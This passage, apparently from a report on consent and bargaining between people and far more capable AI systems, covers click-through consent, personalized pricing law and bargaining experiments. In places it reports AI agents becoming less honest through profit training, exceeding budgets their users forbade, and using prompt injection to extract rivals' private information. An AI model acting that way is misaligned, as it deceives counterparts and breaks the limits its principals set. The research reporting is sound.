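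A regulator could do better by looking at the whole system instead of a single sale. It could demand the AI's instructions and conversation records, or run an experiment that assigns some people to the company's AI and others to a neutral one. But instructions are useful evidence only if the company wrote some, and the small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit became less honest without being told to. The Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behavior as well as those designed to, but a company could still argue that a technique its AI picked up in training was not "purposefully" manipulative.

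## Fifth test: could the weaker side understand the terms?

Suppose the company's AI doesn't try to sway the farmer. It just sends a contract, and the farmer scrolls to the end and clicks "I agree". Courts usually treat the click as consent to every clause, whether or not the farmer read or understood any of them.

### How a click came to count as agreement

This way of getting agreement is called notice and consent. A company publishes its terms, and anyone who then clicks a button, or in some versions keeps using the service, has agreed to them. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) traces its use in online privacy to the late 1990s, when American companies began posting privacy policies voluntarily. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, told Congress that people could exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen". European privacy law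 doesn't accept silence as consent.

According to McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, regulators hoped that customers would read the policies and pick the websites that protected them best, and that competition would push the other sites to improve. Publishing the terms would also narrow the kind of knowledge gap between buyers and sellers that spoils the market for used cars. And it allowed the Commission to take action against a company that broke its published promises.

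Contract law reaches a similar result through the "duty to read", which binds people to what they sign even if they never read it. *Mass Market Standard Form Contracts* (2014) defends the rule by arguing that the other side must be able to rely on a signature. The duty also applies to people who can't read. They are expected to find someone to explain the contract to them, which is reasonable as long as someone is able to explain it.

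### What people do with the terms

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) describes an experiment in which 543 undergraduates signed up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The terms should have taken about 16 minutes to read, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and half spent 14 seconds or less. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms, and 98 percent missed the clauses the researchers had planted.

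*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 adults aged 50 and over, this time with terms that demanded a kidney. Eighty-three percent accepted, and only four people mentioned the kidney when asked if anything worried them. They spent an average of 81 seconds on NameDrop's terms, though they said they had spent 12 or 13 minutes reading the terms of real social networks.

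Participants in the repeat thought they were evaluating a site before its launch, so they may have been more careless than usual. Some may have noticed the kidney clause and taken it for a joke. But real shoppers read even less. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

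This counts against a theory that Bakos and colleagues set out to test, which holds that a few careful readers protect everyone else, because a seller in a competitive market will drop harsh terms for all its customers if enough buyers refuse them. One reader in a thousand is probably too few. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, also found that people who read a license were just as likely to buy the software when its terms were one-sided. The protection also depends on everyone getting the same contract. An AI could write a different one for each farmer in the valley, so one farmer's careful reading wouldn't protect the others.

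Skipping the license for a cheap program may be sensible, since the terms will probably never matter. A farmer selling land has much more reason to read. But even a conscientious person can't read everything. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor looked at the privacy policies of 75 popular websites and found that a typical one ran to about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would have taken 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, when people spent only about 72 minutes a day online. Policies have grown longer since.

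An AI assistant can now read a privacy policy in seconds and point out a clause the user would object to. So when people skip the terms because they are bored or short of time, AI may make their consent better informed.

### Clear clauses, unclear contract

Extra time wouldn't help a reader who can't work out what the terms will lead to. Suppose the company offers the farmer $300,000, plus the right to stay in the farmhouse and work forty acres for thirty years. The contract has 400 clauses, all in plain English. Under clause 12, the farmer pays the valley's average price for water. Clause 97 lets the company grow whatever it likes on its own fields. Clause 340 ends the farmer's right to the house if unpaid water bills reach $20,000. Once the company owns most of the valley, its choice of crops largely determines the price of water. It can plant crops that need a lot of water in a dry year,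 wait for the farmer to fall behind on the bills, and take back the house.

A good lawyer might spot that. But there are more than ten million ways to choose three clauses out of 400, and a lawyer who checked one combination a minute would need about 88 years of full-time work. Even checking them all wouldn't be enough, because the clauses' combined effect depends on thirty years of weather and prices, on the company's contracts with other farmers, and on how the company uses its rights. If the company's AI can estimate all of that and the farmer can't, only the company knows what the farmer is likely to get. Sharing the AI's calculations with the farmer wouldn't fix this if the farmer couldn't follow them.

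People sign long leases and mortgages even though nobody can foresee thirty years. When two neighbors sign a thirty-year lease, both are guessing, and a surprise is about as likely to help one as the other. Here only the farmer is guessing. The company's AI can go through millions of possible contracts that all look equally fair to the farmer and propose the one that works out best for the company. This is the same adverse selection described earlier for farms, now applied to clauses.

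Solove describes a similar problem in ordinary life. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge the risk, he would have to question the maker's engineers and examine its algorithms, security and contracts with other firms, then do the same for thousands of other companies. But much of his difficulty is a lack of time and access, and the engineers could explain a good deal to him in a month. A superintelligence might not be able to explain its contract to the farmer however long it had.

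### Shorter notices

The usual remedy is to make the terms simpler and more prominent. Solove doubts that this works even for privacy policies. He cites an experiment led by the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar in which simplifying a notice had essentially no effect on how well people understood it. In another study, people couldn't reliably understand a company's practices from any of several formats, including a short standardized one. Short notices also leave out details that matter. Even labels that are easy to understand can fail, as the "Sponsored" labels did in the book experiment.

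With the land contract, a forecast would help the farmer more than a summary of the clauses, which would be useless because each clause is already clear. The farmer could easily understand "in 70 of 100 simulated futures, you lose the house within fifteen years". But the company would run the simulations, and the farmer couldn't check them. The company could make the forecast useful by backing it with a guarantee, such as a promise to pay $150,000 if the farmer loses the house for any reason within thirty years. The farmer would then need to understand only the guarantee, and to be confident that the company would honor it.

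Simplifying the contract would be better still. "The company pays $300,000 and gets the land" is a complete bargain that anybody can follow. Simplifying works less well for deals that are complicated by nature, such as an agreement to run the farm's machinery for thirty years. And a farmer who badly needs the money may be unable to reject the 400 clauses.

### Giving up on disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, go further and argue that lawmakers should stop relying on compulsory disclosure. They found several hundred statutes requiring it in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding. They think it fails because it depends on too many steps: lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better choice. They add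 that disclosure can do harm by taking the place of rules that would work.

*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) recommends that policymakers work out which problems really need regulation and what would help with each. It doesn't propose a single replacement for disclosure, or claim that information is useless. This is sound advice, but it doesn't solve the farmer's problem. A regulator who wanted to ban harmful combinations of clauses would have to find them first, and might be no better at that than the farmer's lawyer. Cruder rules seem more promising. A legislature could require anyone buying a family farm to use a standard two-page deed, though this would prevent some useful deals along with the harmful ones.

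Some disclosure is also worth keeping even if the weaker side never reads it. If the company has to file its contracts publicly, journalists, rival companies and other AI systems can study them, and a court can hold the company to what it wrote.

### Agreeing only to reasonable terms

Karl Llewellyn, the American law professor who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, accepted that people don't read forms. He argued that they agree specifically to the general type of deal and the few terms they actually discussed, such as the price. He thought they give only "blanket assent" to the rest, which covers terms that are not unreasonable or indecent and that don't undermine the ones they discussed.

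Hillman and Rachlinski, in *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, argue that courts should treat online contracts in the same way. Meiklejohn (1994), in *Castles in the Air*, complains that blanket assent is a preconception with no empirical support. Blanket assent is certainly doubtful as a description of what people think in 14 seconds. It makes more sense as a rule about what a company may do with a signature, and such a rule works well for terms that nobody reads. A student can click without much risk because no court would make the student hand over a child.

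It also gives the farmer some protection. The farmer bargained for thirty years in the house, and three clauses about water and crops took that away, so a judge could refuse to let the company evict. But the judge has to be able to see what happened. Suppose a hundred small adjustments, each within the normal range, leave the farmer $150,000 poorer after thirty years than an ordinary tenant would have been. The judge would find no unreasonable clause, and might not be able to tell whether the company had planned the result or the farmer had been unlucky.

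### Weak consent with weak effects

Solove also admits, as the starting point of his own proposal, that most consent is a fiction. He thinks attempts to make it more real can backfire. If the company had the farmer tick a box beside each of the 400 clauses, the farmer would understand no more than before, but the company would have much better evidence of consent.

He proposes that the law recognize "murky consent", a category between consent and refusal. Under Llewellyn's approach, a court sets aside the bad terms and the rest of the contract binds as usual, whereas murky consent would make the whole agreement weaker. It would give a company only limited permission, which people could withdraw. That permission would fail altogether if the company obtained it by trickery, defeated people's reasonable expectations or exposed them to unreasonable risk. The company would also owe them a duty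 of loyalty.

Solove confines the idea to privacy, but it works better than the other remedies when the reader can't understand the terms. A court could compare what a farmer signing such a deal would reasonably expect with what this farmer got, without having to trace how 400 clauses interact. Small losses spread over thirty years would still be hard to judge, but the company would bear more of the risk of writing a contract that nobody else could follow.

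The idea fits land less well than data, because a company can stop using someone's data but can't restore a farm after digging a mine through it. And if the farmer could still cancel the sale once the mine was built, he could threaten to do so and demand more money. Solove wants companies to feel that they are walking through a minefield when they use people's data, but a land buyer who felt that way would offer less money. One compromise would make the land transfer final, since the farmer understood it, and let him out of the thirty-year terms that only the company understood.

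### Why people can consent to surgery

People agree to surgery they couldn't describe and put their savings into funds they don't understand, and few would say that their consent is invalid. By the same reasoning, the farmer may not have to understand the contract.

The comparison shows that consent doesn't require understanding how something works. A patient needs to know what the operation is for, roughly how likely it is to go wrong, and what the alternatives are. But it is safe to agree knowing so little in large part because of protections that don't depend on what the patient understands. The surgeon has a professional duty to act in the patient's interest, and the patient can sue if the surgeon is negligent. Another surgeon with similar training can look at the same scans. The risk estimates come from thousands of earlier patients. Solove points out that the Food and Drug Administration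 checks that a medicine's benefits outweigh its known risks before patients decide whether to take it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count informed consent in medicine among the failures of disclosure, which suggests that these protections matter more than the form the patient signs.

Investors have some of the same protections, including audited accounts and advisers with legal duties to them. Someone who buys a complicated product directly from a bank has fewer, and their position is more like the farmer's.

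The land deal might have none of these protections. The company is more like someone who wants to buy the patient's kidney than like the surgeon, and an ordinary buyer has no duty to put the seller's interests first. The farmer could sue, but the harm might not appear for fifteen years, and the court would need to know what caused it. If the company wrote the contract for this farm alone, there would also be no record of how the same terms had worked out for other farmers.

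A second opinion is the protection the farmer could most easily get today, because the best AI models have close rivals. An AI from a different developer could read all 400 clauses and run its own simulations. It wouldn't have to be as clever as the AI that drafted the contract, since finding a trap can be easier than designing one, but it couldn't be too far behind. A copy of the company's model wouldn't be independent. If the company's AI were far ahead of every other, an honest adviser might only be able to report that it didn't understand the terms.

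Knowing that would still be useful, because the farmer could turn down the 400 clauses and ask for the plain cash sale at $300,000. The terms would then be clear, though the company would still take most of the surplus.

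## Sixth test: how much of the gain does the stronger side take?

At $300,000, the company takes seven-eighths of the $800,000 surplus. If it knew the farmer's reservation price and faced no rival bidder, it could offer $200,001 and keep $799,999.

Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing when it costs the same to supply them, as cinemas do with student tickets. In perfect price discrimination, the seller charges each buyer exactly their reservation price and takes the whole surplus. The $200,001 offer is close to this, but with the buyer setting the price.

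### Five buyers and one seller

Suppose five people value a good at $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. Each wants one unit, and each unit costs the seller $1. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it does best at $6, which earns a profit of $15, compared with $14 at $8 and $12 at $4. If the seller knows what the good is worth to each person, it can charge five different prices.

| Value to the buyer | Buyer's gain at $6 | Seller's gain at $6 | Buyer's gain, perfect discrimination | Seller's gain, perfect discrimination |
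|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4 | $5 | $0 | $9 |
| $8 | $2 | $5 | $0 | $7 |
| $6 | $0 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $4 | No sale | No sale | $0 | $3 |
| $2 | No sale | No sale | $0 | $1 |
| Total | $6 | $15 | $0 | $25 |

Perfect discrimination raises the total surplus from $21 to $25, the maximum possible, so economists would call the result efficient. Two more people get the good, but they pay exactly what it is worth to them, so they gain nothing. The other three lose the $6 they used to gain. Counting completed trades or total wealth would show an improvement, even though no buyer is better off.

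Knowing the farmer's reservation price doesn't even make the land sale more efficient. The farmer would have sold at $300,000 anyway, so the company just gains $99,999 at the farmer's expense.

### When more information helps buyers

A seller who knows more about its buyers doesn't always leave them worse off. *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), studies a monopolist that uses information to sort buyers into groups and charges each group its own price. They proved that, depending on the information, the surplus can be divided in any way within three limits. Buyers can't get less than nothing, the seller can't earn less than it would with its best single price, and the total can't exceed what efficient trade would produce. With the mix of buyers in the table, the seller would get at least $15 and the buyers would get between $0 and $10.

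To see how buyers could gain, suppose there are two people at each value, ten in all. With a single price of $6, the seller earns $30 and the buyers gain $12. Now suppose the seller's data sorts them into three groups:

- One $10 buyer and both $4 buyers. The seller earns $9 whether it charges $4 or $10, so suppose it charges $4.
- The other $10 buyer, with both $8 buyers and both $6 buyers. The best price is $6.
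- Both $2 buyers, who pay $2.

All ten people now get the good. The seller earns $36 and the buyers gain $14, so both sides do better than with a single price. The buyers gain because the data is too crude to separate the first $10 buyer from the two people who would pay only $4.

A seller that could tell the buyers apart would charge that buyer $10. The theorem shows that some information can help the weaker side, but a stronger side that chooses its own information has no reason to limit itself to what helps. The theorem is therefore more useful to a regulator deciding which data companies may use than to a farmer whose buyer already knows everything.

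### Personalized prices in practice

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personalized prices with ZipRecruiter, a website that businesses use to find staff. In 2015 they offered each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten monthly prices at random, from $19 to $399. The usual price was $99. They then estimated how much each business would pay from details it gave when registering, such as its location and employee benefits.

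The best single price was $327, while the best personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. Dubé and Misra estimated that personalizing would raise profits by 19 percent over that single price and reduce customers' total surplus by 25 percent. But 63 percent of customers would get a price below $327, so most of the loss would fall on those willing to pay the most. With a cap of $499, which ZipRecruiter used in practice, profits would still rise by 8 percent and customers would lose only 2 percent of their surplus. In a second experiment with new customers, the capped personalized prices brought in $41.59 per prospect, compared with $37.79 for a flat price of $249, but the difference was just short of statistically significant.

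Whether the 63 percent benefited depends on the baseline. They did better than they would have at $327, but ZipRecruiter had never charged $327, and every personalized price was higher than the $99 it had been charging. Dubé and Misra defend the higher baseline by arguing that the company would eventually have discovered it was underpricing. It did raise its price to $249 soon after the first experiment.

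The personalized prices also earned less than a third of what perfect price discrimination would have. Dubé and Misra tried 62 combinations of the customer data, and every one left customers with less in total than the best single price would have. But restricting the data didn't always help customers, who did slightly worse when prices depended only on employee benefits than when prices also depended on the type of company and the number of job openings.

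Instacart has also tested prices on grocery shoppers. In *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), an investigation by Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, 437 shoppers in four cities added the same groceries to their Instacart carts at the same time. Some saw prices up to 23 percent higher than others did for the same items, according to the television station KRGV (2025). Instacart told CBS (2025) that stores had long tested prices on their own shelves. It ended its own tests within two weeks, the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

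The investigation showed that prices differed, but not that Instacart had fitted them to individual shoppers. Still, Dubé and Misra also used a random price test to learn how to personalize ZipRecruiter's prices.

### What AI sellers can work out

An AI that talks to each customer can get more information than a registration form provides. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent shop for headphones and another sell them. The shopping agent got a description of its customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no dollar amount. A third AI then read the conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay.

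Its average guess rose by a dollar for each extra dollar the researchers had assigned to the customer. It still rose by 93 cents when they deleted everything in the conversation that gave away who the customer was, because the agent's questions revealed enough. Individual guesses were off by $48 on average, for values between $50 and $500, so this wasn't perfect discrimination either. Claude Haiku 4.5 played all three parts, which may have made the customers easier to read.

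Haggling can also reveal a reservation price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the most successful AI sellers opened far above their costs and came down gradually, so buyers who held out paid less than those who gave in early. As in the grocery experiments, training made a model a tougher bargainer. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller trained by trial and error captured more of the available margin than general models such as GPT-5.4.

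A seller can also use a choice of contract terms to learn how much each buyer will pay. *The Negotiation Trap* (Engel 2024) reports an experiment on GPT-4o in which a supplier always made more profit by offering a choice of terms than by offering one standard contract. Some customers will pay extra for more protection, and choosing it can also signal that they would pay more for the product. The effect was larger when the supplier called the least protective version the default and the others "upgrades", and when it set the price only after seeing the customer's choice. No single piece of demographic information raised profits more than the choice of terms did. People may not give away as much as GPT-4o did, but the method would be easy to use on the farmer. Before naming a price, the company could ask whether the farmer would like to keep living in the farmhouse. A farmer who says yes has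 revealed that they would accept less cash if they could keep living there.

### The law on personalized pricing

American regulators call the practice surveillance pricing when it relies on personal data. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered eight firms that supply pricing tools to explain how they worked, according to McCarter & English's *FTC Surveillance Pricing Study Finds Personal Data Is Used*. In January 2025 its staff reported that such firms had access to a wide range of personal data that could influence the price a customer sees. Less than a week later, a new chair closed public comment on the subject, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers' surveillance pricing* (2025).

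Since November 2025, New York State has required businesses to display a notice when they use an algorithm and a shopper's personal data to set a price. Epstein Becker Green's *When Your Data Sets Your Price* gives the required wording: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice doesn't indicate whether the price is higher or lower than anyone else's.

In August 2026 the FTC went further with its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), which would require businesses to disclose personalized prices where customers expect everyone to see the same price. The disclosure would have to explain the basis for the price and the types of data behind it. The FTC said Congress had not given it the power to ban personalized prices outright. The statement was still a draft in mid-November.

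Several states and cities have chosen bans instead. Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) lists a Maryland law that has barred the use of personal data to raise food prices since October 2026, and a New Jersey law against personalized grocery prices. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, adds Connecticut and Seattle. New York's legislature passed a statewide ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. New York City's council passed its own ban on November 12 by 44 votes to 5. The city's bill sets fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exempts genuine discounts, such as those for students and veterans. According to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026), the bill was awaiting the mayor's signature two days after the vote and would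 take effect a year after becoming law.

In the five-buyer example, if a ban forces the seller back to a single price of $6, three buyers regain $6 between them, but the people who would have paid $4 and $2 go without. Buyers as a group are still better off with the ban, because those two gained nothing from buying. If cruder discrimination had let those two pay less than the most they were willing to pay, the ban might not make buyers as a group better off.

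These laws would do little for the farmer. They protect shoppers, and they work by comparing the prices that different people pay for the same product. The farm is unique, so the company could always say that its offer reflected the soil or the location.

### What could limit the stronger side's share

Competition depends least on the farmer's own skill. If a rival company valued the land at $900,000, the two companies would bid the price up to about $900,000, even if the farmer never learned why either wanted it. But a neighbor who would pay $220,000 raises the price only to about $220,000. So a rival protects the farmer from a superintelligence only if it can put the land to nearly as good a use.

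The rivals must also compete with one another. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulated people trading electricity with one another. When language models did all the bidding, the buyers kept their bids high and the sellers took a growing share of the surplus. Unequal ability among the rivals can also do harm. The FTC's statement cites research by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that customers can be worse off when only some companies can personalize prices than when all or none can.

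Resale limits price discrimination because someone who can buy at $2 can sell to someone who is being charged $10. This would work against even the cleverest seller, as long as buyers can find each other and pass the good on. The seller can avoid the problem by selling something that nobody can pass on, such as medical treatment or advice about one particular farm. In the land sale, the equivalent would be a form of competition, in which a speculator who knows the company's plans offers the farmer $400,000 to resell the land to the company.

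Hiding a valuation is the protection most likely to fail. ZipRecruiter's customers could have lied to get a lower price, but Dubé and Misra point out that lying would have led the site to suggest the wrong job candidates, and that nobody could have guessed which answers would lower the price. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, an agent that was given only a secret numerical budget revealed much less, with guesses rising by just 21 cents for each extra dollar of budget. But that agent also had not been told what its customer wanted the headphones for. The farmer could say as little as possible to the company, though an AI with decades of farm records might work out the farmer's valuation anyway.

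The farmer could also refuse an insulting offer, as people in bargaining experiments often do. But if the farmer would rather keep the land than accept less than $300,000, that is effectively the reservation price, and a company that knows this will offer slightly more. It might also try to talk the farmer out of feeling insulted. A binding commitment would be harder to get around. If every farmer in the valley joined a cooperative whose rules forbade selling for less than $600,000, the company would have to pay that or go without the land, however intelligent its AI was. The cooperative would still need a rough idea of what the land was worth to the company, because a minimum of $1,100,000 would prevent the sale.

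An AI agent that bargains for the farmer could help with most of this. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which half the customers had an AI assistant to cancel unwanted extras and make sure they got a car. The assistants saved each of those customers $13.70 a day while the sellers kept their prices and fees fixed. Once the sellers could adapt, they raised their daily rates and the saving fell to $8.70, still about two-thirds of the original amount. Customers without assistants did not pay detectably more. But the sellers ran on a model of roughly the same size as the assistants, so the result is little evidence of how an assistant would do against a far more capable seller.

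If the gap in ability is very large, the limits most likely to keep working are those that don't require the weaker side to outthink the stronger: a capable rival, goods that people can resell, and a binding minimum price. Secrecy probably wouldn't, and an AI agent would help only if it were nearly as capable as the company's.

### Consent with almost nothing to gain

If the sale passes the other five tests, a farmer who accepts $200,001 has consented just as fully as one who accepts $900,000. Shoppers who pay exactly what a coat is worth to them still buy it voluntarily. Taking nearly all the surplus may be unfair or exploitative, but it doesn't by itself make the farmer's consent defective.

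When the stronger side takes nearly all the gain, the seller's consent gives outsiders weaker evidence that the seller benefited. People usually take a voluntary sale as evidence that the seller is better off, because a seller who expected to lose would have refused. That reasoning can survive ordinary mistakes by the seller if the expected gain is large, but almost any mistake will wipe out a gain of one dollar.

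Suppose 100 farmers own land that is really worth $200,000 to each of them. Half think it is worth $190,000 and half think it is worth $210,000. If the company knows what each farmer thinks and offers a dollar more, all 100 will agree to sell. The fifty who undervalued their land will each lose $9,999, and the other fifty will each gain $10,001. If the company paid $300,000 instead, every farmer would come out $100,000 ahead, despite making the same mistakes.

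## What happens when people and AI agents bargain

How close could an AI buyer get to the farmer's reservation price? Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to bargain with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Researchers have begun to test how well such agents bargain against people and against each other.

Bargaining experiments can measure whether the two sides reach a deal, how they split the surplus, and whether the side that does worse notices. Researchers usually assign the reservation prices themselves so that they can calculate the split. When people trade real belongings, nobody knows the true reservation prices, so researchers have to compare what the same item sells for when different agents sell it. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed a bad deal, but they first need to identify who got one.

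### Project Deal

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one they already owned.

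Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model, instead.

For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Opus also completed about two more deals per user than Haiku. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items and probably exaggerate the difference.

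The employees didn't seem to notice. When they rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

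Those rankings are weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With only 28 people, a standard statistical test would miss even a two-to-one preference for Opus more often than not. The fairness ratings are more convincing but unsurprising, because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike has no reason to feel cheated unless they hear about the $65.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded small things with colleagues, and nobody had built an agent to take advantage of the others. Anthropic also points out that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities, in which case the price differences overstate its skill at haggling. A worse price isn't necessarily a loss either, since the owner of the bike may have been glad to get $38 for it.

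### Agents that overspend

An earlier experiment with older models found larger differences between sellers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, homes and electronic devices. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. Weaker models selling to it took in 7 to 14 percent less than it did selling to a copy of itself. When they bought from it, they paid only 1 to 2 percent more.

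Some agents also agreed to prices their users had forbidden. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, went over its budget about 12 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about 6 percent, and the stronger models 3 percent or less. Agents tended to accept the first price within their budget, so buyers with the largest budgets got much smaller discounts. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price.

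Overspending or selling below a set minimum is a more serious failure than haggling badly. If the farmer tells an agent not to sell for less than $200,000 and it gets $201,000, the farmer has at least authorized the price. If it sells for $180,000, the farmer hasn't agreed to the price in any ordinary sense, even if the agent did so willingly. Newer models seem to make this mistake less often, since the strongest models Liang and Xu tested never accepted a contract that lost money.

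### People against AI

The farmer may have no agent and bargain directly with the company's AI. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in an Osaka laboratory divide 100 points with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first player proposes a split, which the second can accept or answer with a counteroffer. The first player can then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

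Refusing an offer reduces what each point is worth, especially to the second player. In the second stage, a point is worth 60 percent of its original value to the first player and 40 percent to the second. In the third stage, the figures are 36 and 16 percent.

If both players cared only about their own points, the first player could open by offering just 16 points. In the final stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36 to that player. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the second stage, since 60 percent of 60 is 36. The second player would keep 40 points, worth 16 to them, and so should accept 16 at the start.

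Hardly anyone played that way. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI. The AI's opening offer was exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases. Offering 40 may have been sensible, because when the AI's points benefited nobody, people rejected about one in seven of its unequal offers, and they might have rejected many more offers of 16.

The AI did worse when people made the first offer. It refused 41 of their offers, and 40 of those times it then proposed a split worth less to it than the offer it had refused. Fu and colleagues had told it only the rules and hadn't tuned it to win.

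People were about as likely to accept an unequal opening offer from the AI as from a person, but they felt less anger and disappointment when bargaining with the AI. In the last five of the ten rounds, they also accepted its unequal offers more readily than people's. In a version where the AI's earnings could determine another participant's pay, they accepted nearly 98 percent of its unequal offers. This could weaken one of the farmer's protections, because a farmer who would angrily refuse an insulting offer from a neighbor might accept it from an AI, particularly one bargaining for somebody else.

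In Chen and Huang's experiment, *Haggling with a bot* (2026), which Fu and colleagues summarize, people playing retailers bargained with AI suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices and more of the surplus when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. This may be because pricing the risk takes calculation, and people couldn't make up for weaker arithmetic by talking.

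These results don't separate how well AI bargains from how people treat it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated how people treat AI by using only human players. They put 2,234 Americans in groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. Each player saw the other two labeled "Human" or "AI".

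In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned about 18 percent less, or 73 pence a round instead of 88. The others left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from the smaller shares they got in the deals they joined. The penalty was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on a person's behalf. A farmer who sends an AI agent to bargain with people might get a worse deal because the agent is an AI. The company's AI would face the same prejudice, but a superintelligence could probably make up for an 18 percent penalty, or avoid it by passing as human.

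### Warmth and dominance

An AI's manner can affect both the deal and how people feel about it. In the experiments in *Brave new procurement deals*, students and professional negotiators played suppliers bargaining with a buyer based on ChatGPT. When the researchers told the chatbot to be competitive, it won bigger discounts and better payment terms than when they told it to be collaborative. But the suppliers trusted it less, were less satisfied with the outcome and less keen to deal with it again.

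So people on the losing side sometimes do notice, unlike those in Project Deal. But they may have been reacting to the chatbot's manner rather than the price, and an AI that got the same discount politely might cause no complaints.

A competition at MIT tested many more bargaining styles. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe how people from around the world wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Agents told to be friendly and sympathetic reached deals more often than cold ones. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more.

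One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, slipping instructions into ordinary messages to try to make opposing AI agents reveal private information. A person would probably recognize such a request as inappropriate, but an AI agent may obey it, so the farmer's agent could give away a reservation price that the farmer would have kept secret.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, warns that warmth may matter less when one side is much more powerful, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when it is treated badly. The company has a reason to be pleasant if the farmer can get water elsewhere, since rudeness might lose it the farmer's business, but it has much less reason if it owns the only canal.

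### Do better models bargain better?

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, argue that AI models don't bargain the way people do. In their experiment, each of four small OpenAI models bargained with a copy of itself over the price of a house. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. People given the same limits typically settled at $230,000, while the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

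The researchers then changed the outside options and the time pressure to make one side stronger or weaker. A better outside option for the seller should raise the price, and a better one for the buyer should lower it. When the models also had details of the house and the local market, their median prices were as follows.

| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
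| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |

In all four situations, GPT-4.1-nano settled on the best possible price for the seller, and GPT-4o-mini settled on the best possible price for the buyer. With o4-mini, the seller got the lowest price when the seller was strong. The models seem to have made little use of their leverage.

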